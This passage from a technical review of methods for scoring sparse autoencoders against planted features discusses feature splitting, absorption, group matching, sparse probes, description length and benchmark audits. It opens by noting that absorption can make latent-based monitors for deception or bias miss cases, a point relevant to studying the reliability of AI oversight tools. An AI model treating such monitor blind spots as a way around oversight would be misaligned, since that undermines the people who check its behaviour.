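Suppose a dictionary reconstructs the data perfectly, but absorption keeps its broad latent from firing on some of the examples it should cover. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires on 95% of the words starting with "S" and misses an arbitrary 5%. Someone who uses this latent as an alarm will miss those cases. In their original paper on absorption, Chanin and colleagues were especially concerned about latents for bias or deceptive behaviour, where a monitor needs to catch every case.

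Some researchers object even to splits that have no exceptions. Martin-Linares and Ling share the worry that the model may use the general category. *Tree SAE* calls splitting a pathology, and *Feature Hedging* counts even interpretable splits against an SAE because a general latent would be preferable. A dictionary without a latent for a broad concept is less convenient for monitoring that concept.

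The critic can reply that latents can be read together. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the main latent for "starts with S" misses 30% of the relevant tokens, but other latents fire on every token it misses, so together they cover all of the relevant tokens. In the animal example, checking whether any of the latents for the four kinds fires will detect every animal.

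Results from SynthSAEBench support this reply. Chanin trained classifiers to detect single planted features from 16 latents at a time. Their accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, although the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin counts this as a weakness of the classifiers, because they can't distinguish good SAEs from very good ones. But differences in MCC therefore hardly matter to someone who only wants to detect planted features.

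Combining latents has drawbacks, though. The classifiers needed labelled examples to find the right 16 latents, and an SAE is most useful when nobody has labels. Their test sets also contained about equal numbers of inputs with and without the feature. If only 1% of inputs had the feature, a classifier that is right 99% of the time on both kinds of input would be wrong in about half of its detections. Similarly, a simple alarm that goes off when any of 64 narrow latents fires can be wrong on up to 6.4% of inputs if each latent fires wrongly on 0.1%.

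An alarm that combines several latents may also miss new cases. If it combines the latents for dogs, cats, horses and cows, it may not detect the first goat. A latent along $p$ would detect the goat, as long as the model represents goats as animals.

Whether a finer answer is good enough depends on the use. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) argues that researchers should validate a latent separately for monitoring and for steering. It reports five cases in which a latent passed the test for one and scored exactly zero on the other. It also warns against triggering automatic actions based on whether a latent fires. A testbed of generated vectors has no inherent use, so its builder has to specify one before anyone can say that two answers are equally good for it.

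### When a low score does show a bad method

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have an answer to the critic's conclusion. The linear representation hypothesis holds by construction in their lower-bound test, so an SAE's failure there can't be blamed on the hypothesis. The recommended SAEs can't represent every planted feature, so hedging is expected. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this as the problem to solve, and they want designs that find clean features even when the SAE is too narrow.

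This defence works if the data determine the planted features. For example, on the simpler version of Korznikov and colleagues' flat data, TopK succeeded while three other designs failed, so a method can find these features. Because the data have no planted hierarchy, granularity doesn't explain why the other designs missed them.

The defence can also work when the data don't determine a single answer, provided that the builder has a reason to want the planted list. In the two-feature case above, a clean "animal" latent has an error of 0.100 and the mixture has an error of 0.070, so an SAE that learns the mixture has minimised its loss correctly. If the builder's stated goal is a clean direction for "animal", a low score is useful because it shows that this loss is unsuitable for the goal. That conclusion depends on the builder's goal as well as the data.

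Without such a reason, the defence fails wherever several dictionaries fit about equally well. SynthSAEBench-16k is close to this case, because merging a parent with its child adds little error. The high scores of supervised classifiers on the same data don't show which level of detail is right either, because their labels already specify it.

Calling the testbed a lower bound also assumes that language models are at least as hard for SAEs in every relevant way, which isn't certain. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that the planted directions overlap more than trillions of features would in a modern large model, although smaller models may have a similar overlap. Near-ties may also be more common in the testbed, because siblings never occur together and a child's strength always scales with its parent's. An SAE could do poorly on the testbed because of these properties and do better on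 a language model.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark reproduces several patterns from language models. For instance, Matryoshka SAEs have good latents but poor reconstruction in both settings. This is decent evidence that rankings of SAE designs carry over to language models, but it doesn't show whether a particular SAE lost points for missing a feature or for describing it at a coarser or finer level.

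A builder can test whether a coarser or finer answer is an error by comparing the SAE's training loss with that of the planted dictionary under the same limits. If the planted dictionary's loss is clearly lower, training failed to find it and the SAE's low score is fair. If the SAE's loss is lower, the planted dictionary is not the best solution to the training objective, as in the experiment with an L0 of 5. Roughly equal losses suggest that the objective doesn't distinguish between the two. Repeating the runs also helps, because, as Nelson and colleagues note, a method that returns a different dictionary each time can't be recovering the true one reliably.

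### A test for telling alternatives from errors

Published definitions of splitting are mostly enough to judge an individual answer. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting by when latents fire. The narrow latents should rarely fire on the same input, and together they should cover the same inputs as the broad one. In the model of Suvorikova and colleagues, the narrow latents' contributions to the reconstruction also add up to the broad latent's contribution. Absorption leaves the total contribution unchanged too, so a test can't rely on reconstruction alone.

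To count as a finer description, latents must also do more than cover the right inputs. Shi and colleagues discuss a task in which GPT-2 small has to keep track of a position with two possible values. The SAE used at least ten latents for this, and they fired on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no obvious meaning. Unless an experiment shows that these latents have different roles, there is little reason to call them a finer description.

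These points suggest three questions to ask about a group of latents:

1. Do the latents together fire on all the inputs they are supposed to describe, and on no others?
2. Do they reconstruct only what belongs to those inputs? A finer answer should reproduce the planted vector. A coarser one may average over differences within a family, but it shouldn't include features from outside it.
3. Do the boundaries between latents, and around the whole group, follow differences in the data?

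A single latent that passes on all three questions for a family of planted features is a valid coarser answer, and several latents that pass for one planted feature are a valid finer answer. Anything else is an error. The last question is about the data rather than the builder's list, so two lists that generate identical vectors lead to the same verdict.

| Answer | Right inputs | Right content | Real boundaries | Verdict |
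|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for the average animal | Yes | Yes, without the differences between kinds | Yes | Valid coarser answer |
| "Lily" and "female names except Lily" | Yes, as a pair | Yes | Yes | Valid finer answer, as a pair |
| "Dog" with some "leash" mixed in | No | No | No | Error |

The average animal passes because all four kinds share the direction $p$. This holds even if the builder planted each kind as a whole and never listed "animal", because the data still contains the shared direction. If the four kinds had nothing in common, a latent that fired on all of them would fail the question about boundaries.

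The pair of name latents passes because "Lily" has its own direction, so the boundary between the latents is real. This verdict applies only to the pair, since the larger latent on its own still misses "Lily".

The "dog" latent fails because it fires on leashes without dogs, and a leash is not a kind of dog. In experiments by Chanin and colleagues, an SAE with a second latent perfectly separated two features that had exactly these frequencies, even under the weak sparsity penalty that had produced the mixture.

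## Scores that accept more than one level of detail

A researcher can ask the three questions above about a few latents by hand, but a benchmark has to grade thousands automatically. It therefore needs a score that credits valid coarser and finer answers without rewarding useless ones. Researchers have tried several such scores on SAEs. Others are only proposals or come from neighbouring fields.

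The animal example gives a quick way to compare these scores. The tree and the kinds dictionary both reconstruct the data exactly, so a tolerant score should give both full marks, whichever one the builder planted. The average animal should get credit for "animal" but not for telling dogs from cats.

The comparison should also include a useless answer, such as a lookup dictionary, which stores the data without describing it and so should score badly. Suppose strengths vary slightly, so that 1,000 training animals (250 of each kind) are all different, but not by enough to matter for the other dictionaries. The lookup dictionary has 1,000 latents, one for each of these animals. On a new animal, the latent for the most similar stored animal fires. The scores for all these dictionaries are calculated by hand.

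### Matching groups of latents

Group matching lets one planted feature match several latents and counts the feature as detected if any of them fires. When the tree is planted, "animal" matches the group of latents for the four kinds, and "dog" matches the whole-dog latent. Every planted feature then gets an F1 of 1.00. If each feature can match only one latent, "animal" gets 0.40 and the average over the five features is 0.88. The average animal gets 0.52 under either rule.

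Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tried group matching on SAEs for image models, comparing latents with human labels such as the pattern on a bird's belly. Their procedure picks the latent that best matches the labelled images and sets aside the images on which that latent fires. It repeats this on the remaining images until another latent no longer improves F1. In their main experiments, a group could have at most three latents. Groups consistently matched the labels better than single latents did.

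Their motivating example doesn't quite fit the procedure. They suggest that "striped belly" might split into one latent for stripes and another for the belly. But a group that counts as active when either latent fires would also be active for birds with striped wings. Detecting a striped belly requires both latents to fire, so this kind of matching handles splitting but not composition.

Without a limit on group size, the lookup dictionary gets a perfect score, because its 250 dog latents together fire on every dog. Testing on new animals doesn't help, since the stored animal most similar to a new dog is another dog. A limit of three latents per group lowers its average F1 to 0.02, while the kinds dictionary still gets 0.97. But the same limit would fail a valid split into 64 latents. Whoever sets the limit, or penalizes each extra latent, is deciding how much splitting is acceptable.

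Larger dictionaries also produce more good matches by chance. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. After this correction, two of the four designs scored highest on the bird images with 256 or 512 latents, although the largest SAEs had 4,096.

The idea appeared earlier in two board-game scores, which Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* and Bussmann and colleagues later used. "Coverage" takes the best single latent for each board feature. "Board reconstruction" collects every latent that identifies a feature correctly at least 95% of the time in 1,000 games, then predicts the feature in 1,000 other games whenever any of these latents fires. A large gap between the two scores could indicate splitting, although Karvonen and colleagues don't use it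 that way. Board reconstruction doesn't limit the number of latents in a group, so it would give the lookup dictionary in the animal example a perfect score.

Matching can also run in the other direction, with one latent matched to several planted features. If the builder planted the four kinds of animal, a latent for the average animal then gets a full score as their union. So does a latent that fires on dogs and leashes, unless the builder restricts unions to members of one family. *Redefining Instance Matching* (2026) defines both directions for image segmentation, where programs divide pictures into objects. It recommends letting several predicted segments share one true segment only when the division is legitimate, for instance when a program recovers a long, thin object in pieces. The rule leaves open how to recognise a legitimate division, which is also the hard part for SAEs.

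Suvorikova and colleagues compare two trained SAEs with a softer kind of group matching. Each latent gets a weight proportional to its average squared strength, and an algorithm moves the weights of one dictionary onto the other with the smallest total penalty. The penalty for moving a unit of weight is 0 between latents that always fire in proportion and 2 between latents that never fire together. A broad latent can divide its weight among several narrow ones. No latent can receive more than its own weight, so one latent can't be matched to every latent in the other dictionary.

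A builder could put the planted features on one side of this comparison. Moving the tree onto the lookup dictionary would cost about 1.9, close to the maximum, so this method needs no separate penalty for size. But moving the tree onto the exact kinds dictionary costs 0.5, and so does moving it onto the average animal. (These figures leave out a smoothing term that Suvorikova and colleagues add.) With the kinds dictionary, the parent's weight has a high cost to move, because each kind is absent from most animals. With the average animal, the children's weight does. The total cost therefore doesn't show whether the description changed or detail was lost, but the list of moves does.

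### Probes on a few latents at a time

A *k*-sparse probe is a classifier that uses only *k* latents. The researcher picks a target, such as "animal", selects the *k* most useful latents and trains the classifier on them. The table shows the probe's accuracy for "animal" when half of the test inputs contain no animal.

| Dictionary | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
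| Average animal | 1.00 | – | – | – |
| Kinds | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Tree in which the dog latent has absorbed "animal" | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lookup | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The shape of this curve measures splitting. An even split produces equal steps, as in the row for the kinds, while absorption produces a high start and then a small gain for each exception. The first-letter experiments described earlier used the same idea, counting the latents needed to recognise a letter.

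The average animal has perfect accuracy on "animal" but only 0.79 on "dog", and it has no further latents to add. Probing several levels of a family therefore shows what a coarse dictionary lacks. The second perpendicular tree also gets a perfect score, because probes depend on when latents fire and not on their directions.

Probes with a small *k* don't reward the lookup dictionary, but a dictionary with one latent for every possible group can still score well on them. Four kinds of animal form 15 non-empty groups, so with 15 latents, a single latent is enough for "dog", "animal", "dog or cow" or any other target the builder picks. Each animal activates eight of these latents, which puts the dictionary at a disadvantage when only SAEs with the same L0 are compared.

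### The 2026 audit of probing scores

Chanin's audit of SAEBench is the most thorough test of probing on planted features. He trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench-16k, using five designs at seven L0 values each, all with 4,096 latents. The probes had 92 targets, which were either single planted features or combinations of two or three joined by AND or OR.

He then checked whether probing accuracy ranked the SAEs in the same order as MCC. A rank correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

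| Target of the probe | *k* = 1 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single feature among the 4,096 most common | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Mix of such features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Mix of common and rarer features | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Single rarer feature | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Mix of rarer features | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |

The last two rows are controls. An SAE with 4,096 latents has no room for the rarer features, so its accuracy on them shouldn't indicate its quality. The correlations are weak or negative, as expected.

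The drop to 0.49 for single features probably comes from the near-perfect accuracy at *k* = 16, which leaves little to rank. Extra latents improve the agreement on mixed targets, which are harder. A benchmark that uses a large *k* should therefore include mixed targets.

The audit can't show whether probing treats levels of detail fairly, because it compares the probes with MCC, which assumes the planted level. With the tree planted, MCC ranks the average animal (0.89) above the exact kinds dictionary (0.71). A score that corrected this order would agree with MCC less often and so do worse in the audit. The high correlations do show that the probes can replace MCC when nobody has a list of the true features, as with language models. Validating a tolerant score would require a panel that includes exact dictionaries at several levels, built by hand like the perfect SAE that Chanin used as a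 control.

Another of the audit's criteria conflicts with measuring splitting. Chanin expects a score to rank SAEs in the same order at every *k*, but if one SAE splits more than another, the order should sometimes change with *k*. SAEBench's original probing test ranked four similar Matryoshka SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B in partly opposite orders at *k* = 1 and *k* = 10, with a correlation of −0.4. Noise is the likelier cause here, since the four SAEs barely differed. On a version of the test with 113 data sets instead of five, a different SAE scored highest at *k* = 16 for each of three training seeds. Repeated training runs are therefore needed before treating a curve over *k* as evidence of splitting.

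### Scoring by what an SAE lets a researcher do

Another approach is to test whether the latents help with a chosen task, whatever they represent. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) did this in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, using a task that GPT-2 small performs well. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Three attributes describe each sentence: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first.

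They built a supervised dictionary from these labels. The vector for each value of an attribute is the average activation over all sentences with that value, minus the overall average. Replacing one of these vectors with another changed the model's answer in the intended way more than 80% of the time. This showed that the three attributes fit the model's computation and gave the researchers a standard for judging SAEs.

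The central test doesn't require the SAE to have a latent for each attribute. To change a name, the researchers take the activations for two sentences that differ only in that name. They search for a small set of latents to remove from the first activation and add from the second, bringing the result as close as possible to the second activation. The chosen latents can differ between sentences. The researchers count the latents changed, measure how much of the activation the edit removes, and check the model's answer.

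Makelov and colleagues designed the test this way because one task can have several equally useful descriptions. For example, a dictionary might describe a name with a large "female name" vector plus a small correction for "Mary". Editing a name then takes two replacements instead of one. But the correction may point in a very different direction from the supervised vector for "Mary", so the dictionary would seem to have missed the name if judged by cosine similarity. They also tried a supervised dictionary with separate vectors for "Mary, first" and "Mary, second", which behaved much like the original one. The position information was divided between the two names' vectors, as the parent in the animal example can move into its children.

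In the animal example, the task could be to turn a dog into a cat. Suppose every input also has one of four colours, with directions at right angles to everything else:

| Dictionary | Latents changed | Share of the activation removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 2 | 1/3 |
| Kinds, with separate colours | 2 | 2/3 |
| One latent for each combination of animal and colour | 2 | All of it |
| Average animal, with separate colours | Impossible | – |

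A score that only counted latents would rate the combined dictionary as perfect, even though it can't change an animal without also replacing its colour. Measuring the share of the activation removed reveals this problem. But that share is also twice as large for the kinds dictionary as for the tree, so a strict limit on it would again favour the tree. If the inputs had no colours, the kinds dictionary would also replace the whole activation, so the test needs inputs that carry several attributes at once.

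The supervised dictionary did better than the SAEs in the 2024 paper. In SAEs trained only on the task sentences, editing a few latents could change the order of the names but had limited success with the name that appears once. SAEs trained on general text often needed edits to 32 latents or more, and did about as well as SAEs that had random, frozen decoder directions and were trained on the task sentences. A later version of *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* reports that newer designs, including TopK, are competitive with the supervised dictionary. The earlier gap therefore probably came from those particular SAEs, and a good dictionary can score well on the test even if a researcher didn't build it by hand.

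Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of attributes remains subjective, and they tested only one task on one model. Their search compares activations geometrically, so a testbed builder could run it on generated vectors by producing each input twice and changing one planted feature the second time, though this remains a proposal.

### Errors that forgive refinement

Computer vision researchers faced the same problem long before SAEs. Asked to divide a photograph into objects, one person outlines a dog and another outlines its head, body and legs. Martin, Fowlkes and colleagues (2001), in *A Database of Human Segmented Natural Images*, wanted an error measure that would treat these answers as consistent. For two segmentations $S_1$ and $S_2$, let $R(S, p)$ be the segment of $S$ that contains pixel $p$. The error at that pixel is

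$$E(S_1, S_2, p) = \frac{|R(S_1,p) \setminus R(S_2,p)|}{|R(S_1,p)|}$$

This is the share of the first segment that lies outside the second. It is zero if the first segment lies entirely inside the second, as the dog's head lies inside the dog. For a whole image of $n$ pixels, they combine the errors in two ways:

$$\text{GCE} = \frac{1}{n}\min\Big(\sum_p E(S_1,S_2,p),\ \sum_p E(S_2,S_1,p)\Big)$$

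$$\text{LCE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_p \min\big(E(S_1,S_2,p),\ E(S_2,S_1,p)\big)$$

The global consistency error (GCE) requires the same segmentation to be finer throughout the image, while the local consistency error (LCE) lets each be finer in different parts.

People agreed well by these measures, even though the number of segments in one image could vary tenfold. The average GCE was 0.11 between two people's segmentations of the same image and 0.28 between a computer program's and a person's.

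But two trivial answers get a perfect score on any image. A single segment for the whole image contains every other segment, and single-pixel segments fit inside any others. Even in the human data, some segmentations of one image were so coarse that segmentations of completely different images counted as refinements of them, with zero error.

To prevent this, Martin and colleagues compare only segmentations with roughly equal numbers of segments. If three people divided an image into 4, 9 and 13 segments, the program also has to produce versions with 4, 9 and 13.

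A builder could apply these errors to SAEs by treating inputs as pixels and the set of inputs on which each latent fires as a segment. This works directly only if one latent in a family fires at a time, so for the tree the builder would have to score each level separately. With the four kinds planted, the kinds dictionary, the average animal and the lookup dictionary all have zero error. If one latent fires on all dogs and half of the cats, and another fires on the remaining animals, the GCE is 0.125, because the two latents split the cats between them.

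The measure thus penalises boundaries that cross planted ones, but not those inside a planted feature. Even an arbitrary division of dogs into thirds goes unpenalised, so the measure only partly tests whether boundaries are real. Requiring equal numbers of latents removes most of the benefit of trivial answers, but the builder then needs an answer at every size an SAE might return.

### Several answer keys for one data set

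The builder of a testbed can write such answers in advance by listing several dictionaries that describe the same generated data. For the animals, these answer keys could be the tree, the four kinds and the average animal. The scorer compares each family of latents with the key of the same size and reports which key it used. The kinds dictionary then gets an MCC of 1.00 instead of 0.71. The average animal also gets 1.00, but against the single-latent key, and the report should add that this key keeps only 62.5% of the squared length.

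No testbed described here scores SAEs this way. One practical problem is that the second perpendicular tree would still get only 0.60, from the tree key. Adding keys can't solve this because there are infinitely many such trees. The scorer would have to evaluate trees by when their latents fire.

The list can also become very long. In SynthSAEBench-16k, a latent can merge a parent with its child, or a longer chain of features. One extra entry for every such chain would add 29,184 directions to the existing 16,384. A longer list also makes bad latents more likely to match an entry closely by chance. To correct for this, the scorer could subtract the score of an untrained SAE against the same keys, as Klotz and colleagues do for group matching.

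A builder can compare whole hierarchies instead of writing separate keys. *Benchmarks, Algorithms, and Metrics for Hierarchical Disentanglement* (2021) does this for a method that learns a hierarchy from data. One score counts the insertions, deletions and edits needed to turn the learned hierarchy into the planted one. Another, purity, measures what share of each lowest-level learned group belongs to a single planted group. On the animals, the kinds have a purity of 1 and the average animal has 0.25. The lookup dictionary also has a purity of 1, so purity should be used with the first score. But the first score would penalise the kinds dictionary for having no parent, which limits that score's use as a tolerant one.

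### Sweeps over dictionary size

A researcher can train SAEs at many widths and report the results for each, instead of deciding which width is right. In their announcement of SAEBench, Can and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs that differed in size, sparsity, design and training time. They found that the best SAE depends on the task, and they declined to combine their measurements into a single number because that would hide the trade-offs.

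A sweep can also measure splitting directly. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) counts the latents in a small dictionary that have more than one counterpart in a larger one. Two latents are counterparts if their cosine similarity is above 0.5. The paper studies transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. It found that 57.0% of the small dictionary's latents had more than one counterpart when the dictionary grew from about 4,000 latents to 32,000. For a method that decomposes the model's weights instead of its activations, the figure was 2.7% after the same eightfold growth.

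In the animal example, the average animal has a similarity of 0.79 with each of the four kinds, so this count correctly reports a split. It would also report a split if "blue" turned into "blue square" and "blue circle", although that is composition. A method that leaves its extra latents unused would get a perfect 0%, so the count needs a check that the larger dictionary describes something new. The count also does not show whether a split is valid. A testbed builder can sweep the width to see where each planted level appears, but picking the best width for each method afterwards would favour methods with more attempts.

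### Charging for the length of the description

Most of these scores need some charge for size, and description length supplies one in bits. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending activations to someone who already has the SAE's decoder. For a dictionary with *D* latents and *B* bits for each strength, the message for one input needs at most about

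$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits, since the sender has to name each active latent and state its strength. A public SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 needs 1,405 bits at 7 bits per strength. Sending the 768 numbers in the activation directly takes 5,376. At the other extreme is one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. The formula gives about 2,006 bits for this. (Ayonrinde and colleagues print 13,993, which appears to come from multiplying the two terms instead of adding them.)

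For the animals, the formula gives 18.6 bits for the tree and 9 for the kinds. The tree's figure is too high because a sender doesn't need to name a parent that is always present. The formula gives the lookup dictionary 17 bits, fewer than the tree. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that the bits needed to send the decoder become negligible with enough data, but a lookup dictionary grows with the data. If the sender also uses 7 bits for each of the five numbers in every decoder direction, the lookup dictionary needs 52 bits per animal, while the tree stays below 19.

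Unlike a sparsity penalty, description length favours a combined latent only when its features occur together often enough. Suppose "blue" and "square" are each present on 10% of inputs. If they are independent, encoding which features are present takes 0.94 bits per input with separate latents. It takes 0.95 bits with three latents for "blue only", "square only" and "blue square", although their L0 is lower. If the two features occur together on 8% of inputs, the three-latent version takes only 0.69 bits.

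Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this on SAEs for images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with equal reconstruction error. Wide, sparse SAEs had latents that looked like whole digits, and narrow ones had latents for small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that several digits share. The error must be held fixed, because otherwise describing every animal as the average animal would score best, at 7 bits. Even with the error fixed, the shortest description may not be the one a researcher needs. In the animal example, the kinds dictionary gives the shortest description, but it has no latent for "animal".

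### Changing one thing in the input

Group matching and probing both rely on correlations, so a group of latents can score well by responding to something correlated with the feature instead of the feature itself. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a solid or a spotted breast. A group of latents scores well if it switches on when its attribute appears and off when it disappears. Trained SAEs scored clearly above zero, while untrained SAEs scored close to zero.

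This check sometimes contradicted the matching score. For TopK SAEs on bird images, group matching kept improving up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edited images peaked at a much smaller dictionary size and then fell sharply, so some matches in large dictionaries were probably accidental.

A testbed's program can generate the same vector again with one planted feature changed, so its builder doesn't need an image editor. When a dog is changed to a cat, the "dog" latent in the kinds dictionary should switch off, but the group of latents for "animal" should stay active. The kinds dictionary passes this test for both features, while the average animal passes the test for "animal" but fails it for "dog".

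The lookup dictionary and a division of dogs into arbitrary thirds also pass, because some latent in the group always fires at the right time. The builder could catch both by changing something irrelevant, such as the exact strength of "dog", and checking whether a different latent in the group fires instead. If one does, the boundary between the latents doesn't follow a planted difference. Nobody appears to have tried this on SAEs, but it would automate the check for real boundaries.

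Interventions on latents have been less reliable than interventions on inputs. The two SAEBench measurements that Chanin advised against both switch latents off and measure the damage to a classifier. In his audit, one had almost no correlation with MCC at its standard setting (−0.03). The other ranked the artificial perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. A perfect copy of the planted list should never score below a trained SAE on such a test, so the problem here is the measurement rather than the choice of level.

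### The remedies side by side

The scores in this table assume that the builder planted the tree, except in the row for refinement-tolerant errors, where the builder planted the four kinds.

| Remedy | Kinds dictionary | Average animal | What can cheat | Tried on SAEs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group matching, no limit | 1.00 | 0.52 | Lookup dictionary | Yes, on board games |
| Group matching, up to three latents | 0.97 | 0.52 | Arbitrary splits into two or three | Yes, by Klotz and colleagues |
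| Moving weights between dictionaries | Cost of 0.5 | Cost of 0.5 | Loss of detail looks like a change of description | Only between two SAEs |
| Probes on *k* latents | "Animal" at 0.63 for *k* = 1, 1.00 for *k* = 4 | "Animal" at 1.00, "dog" at 0.79 | A latent for every grouping | Yes, in Chanin's audit and elsewhere |
| Task-based edits | Dog to cat with two changes | Impossible | One latent per combination, if only the number of changes counts | Yes, on GPT-2 small |
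| Refinement-tolerant errors | No error | No error | Lookup dictionary, or one latent for everything | No, only on images |
| Several answer keys | 1.00 | 1.00 on the coarsest key | Chance matches with a long list | No |
| Sweeps over width | Appears as a split of the average animal | Appears at small widths | Extra latents left unused | Yes |
| Description length | 9 bits, against 18.6 for the tree | 7 bits, but inexact | Lookup dictionary, if the decoder is free | Yes, on handwritten digits |
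| Changes to the input | Passes | Passes only for "animal" | Arbitrary splits, without the extra test | Yes, on image models |
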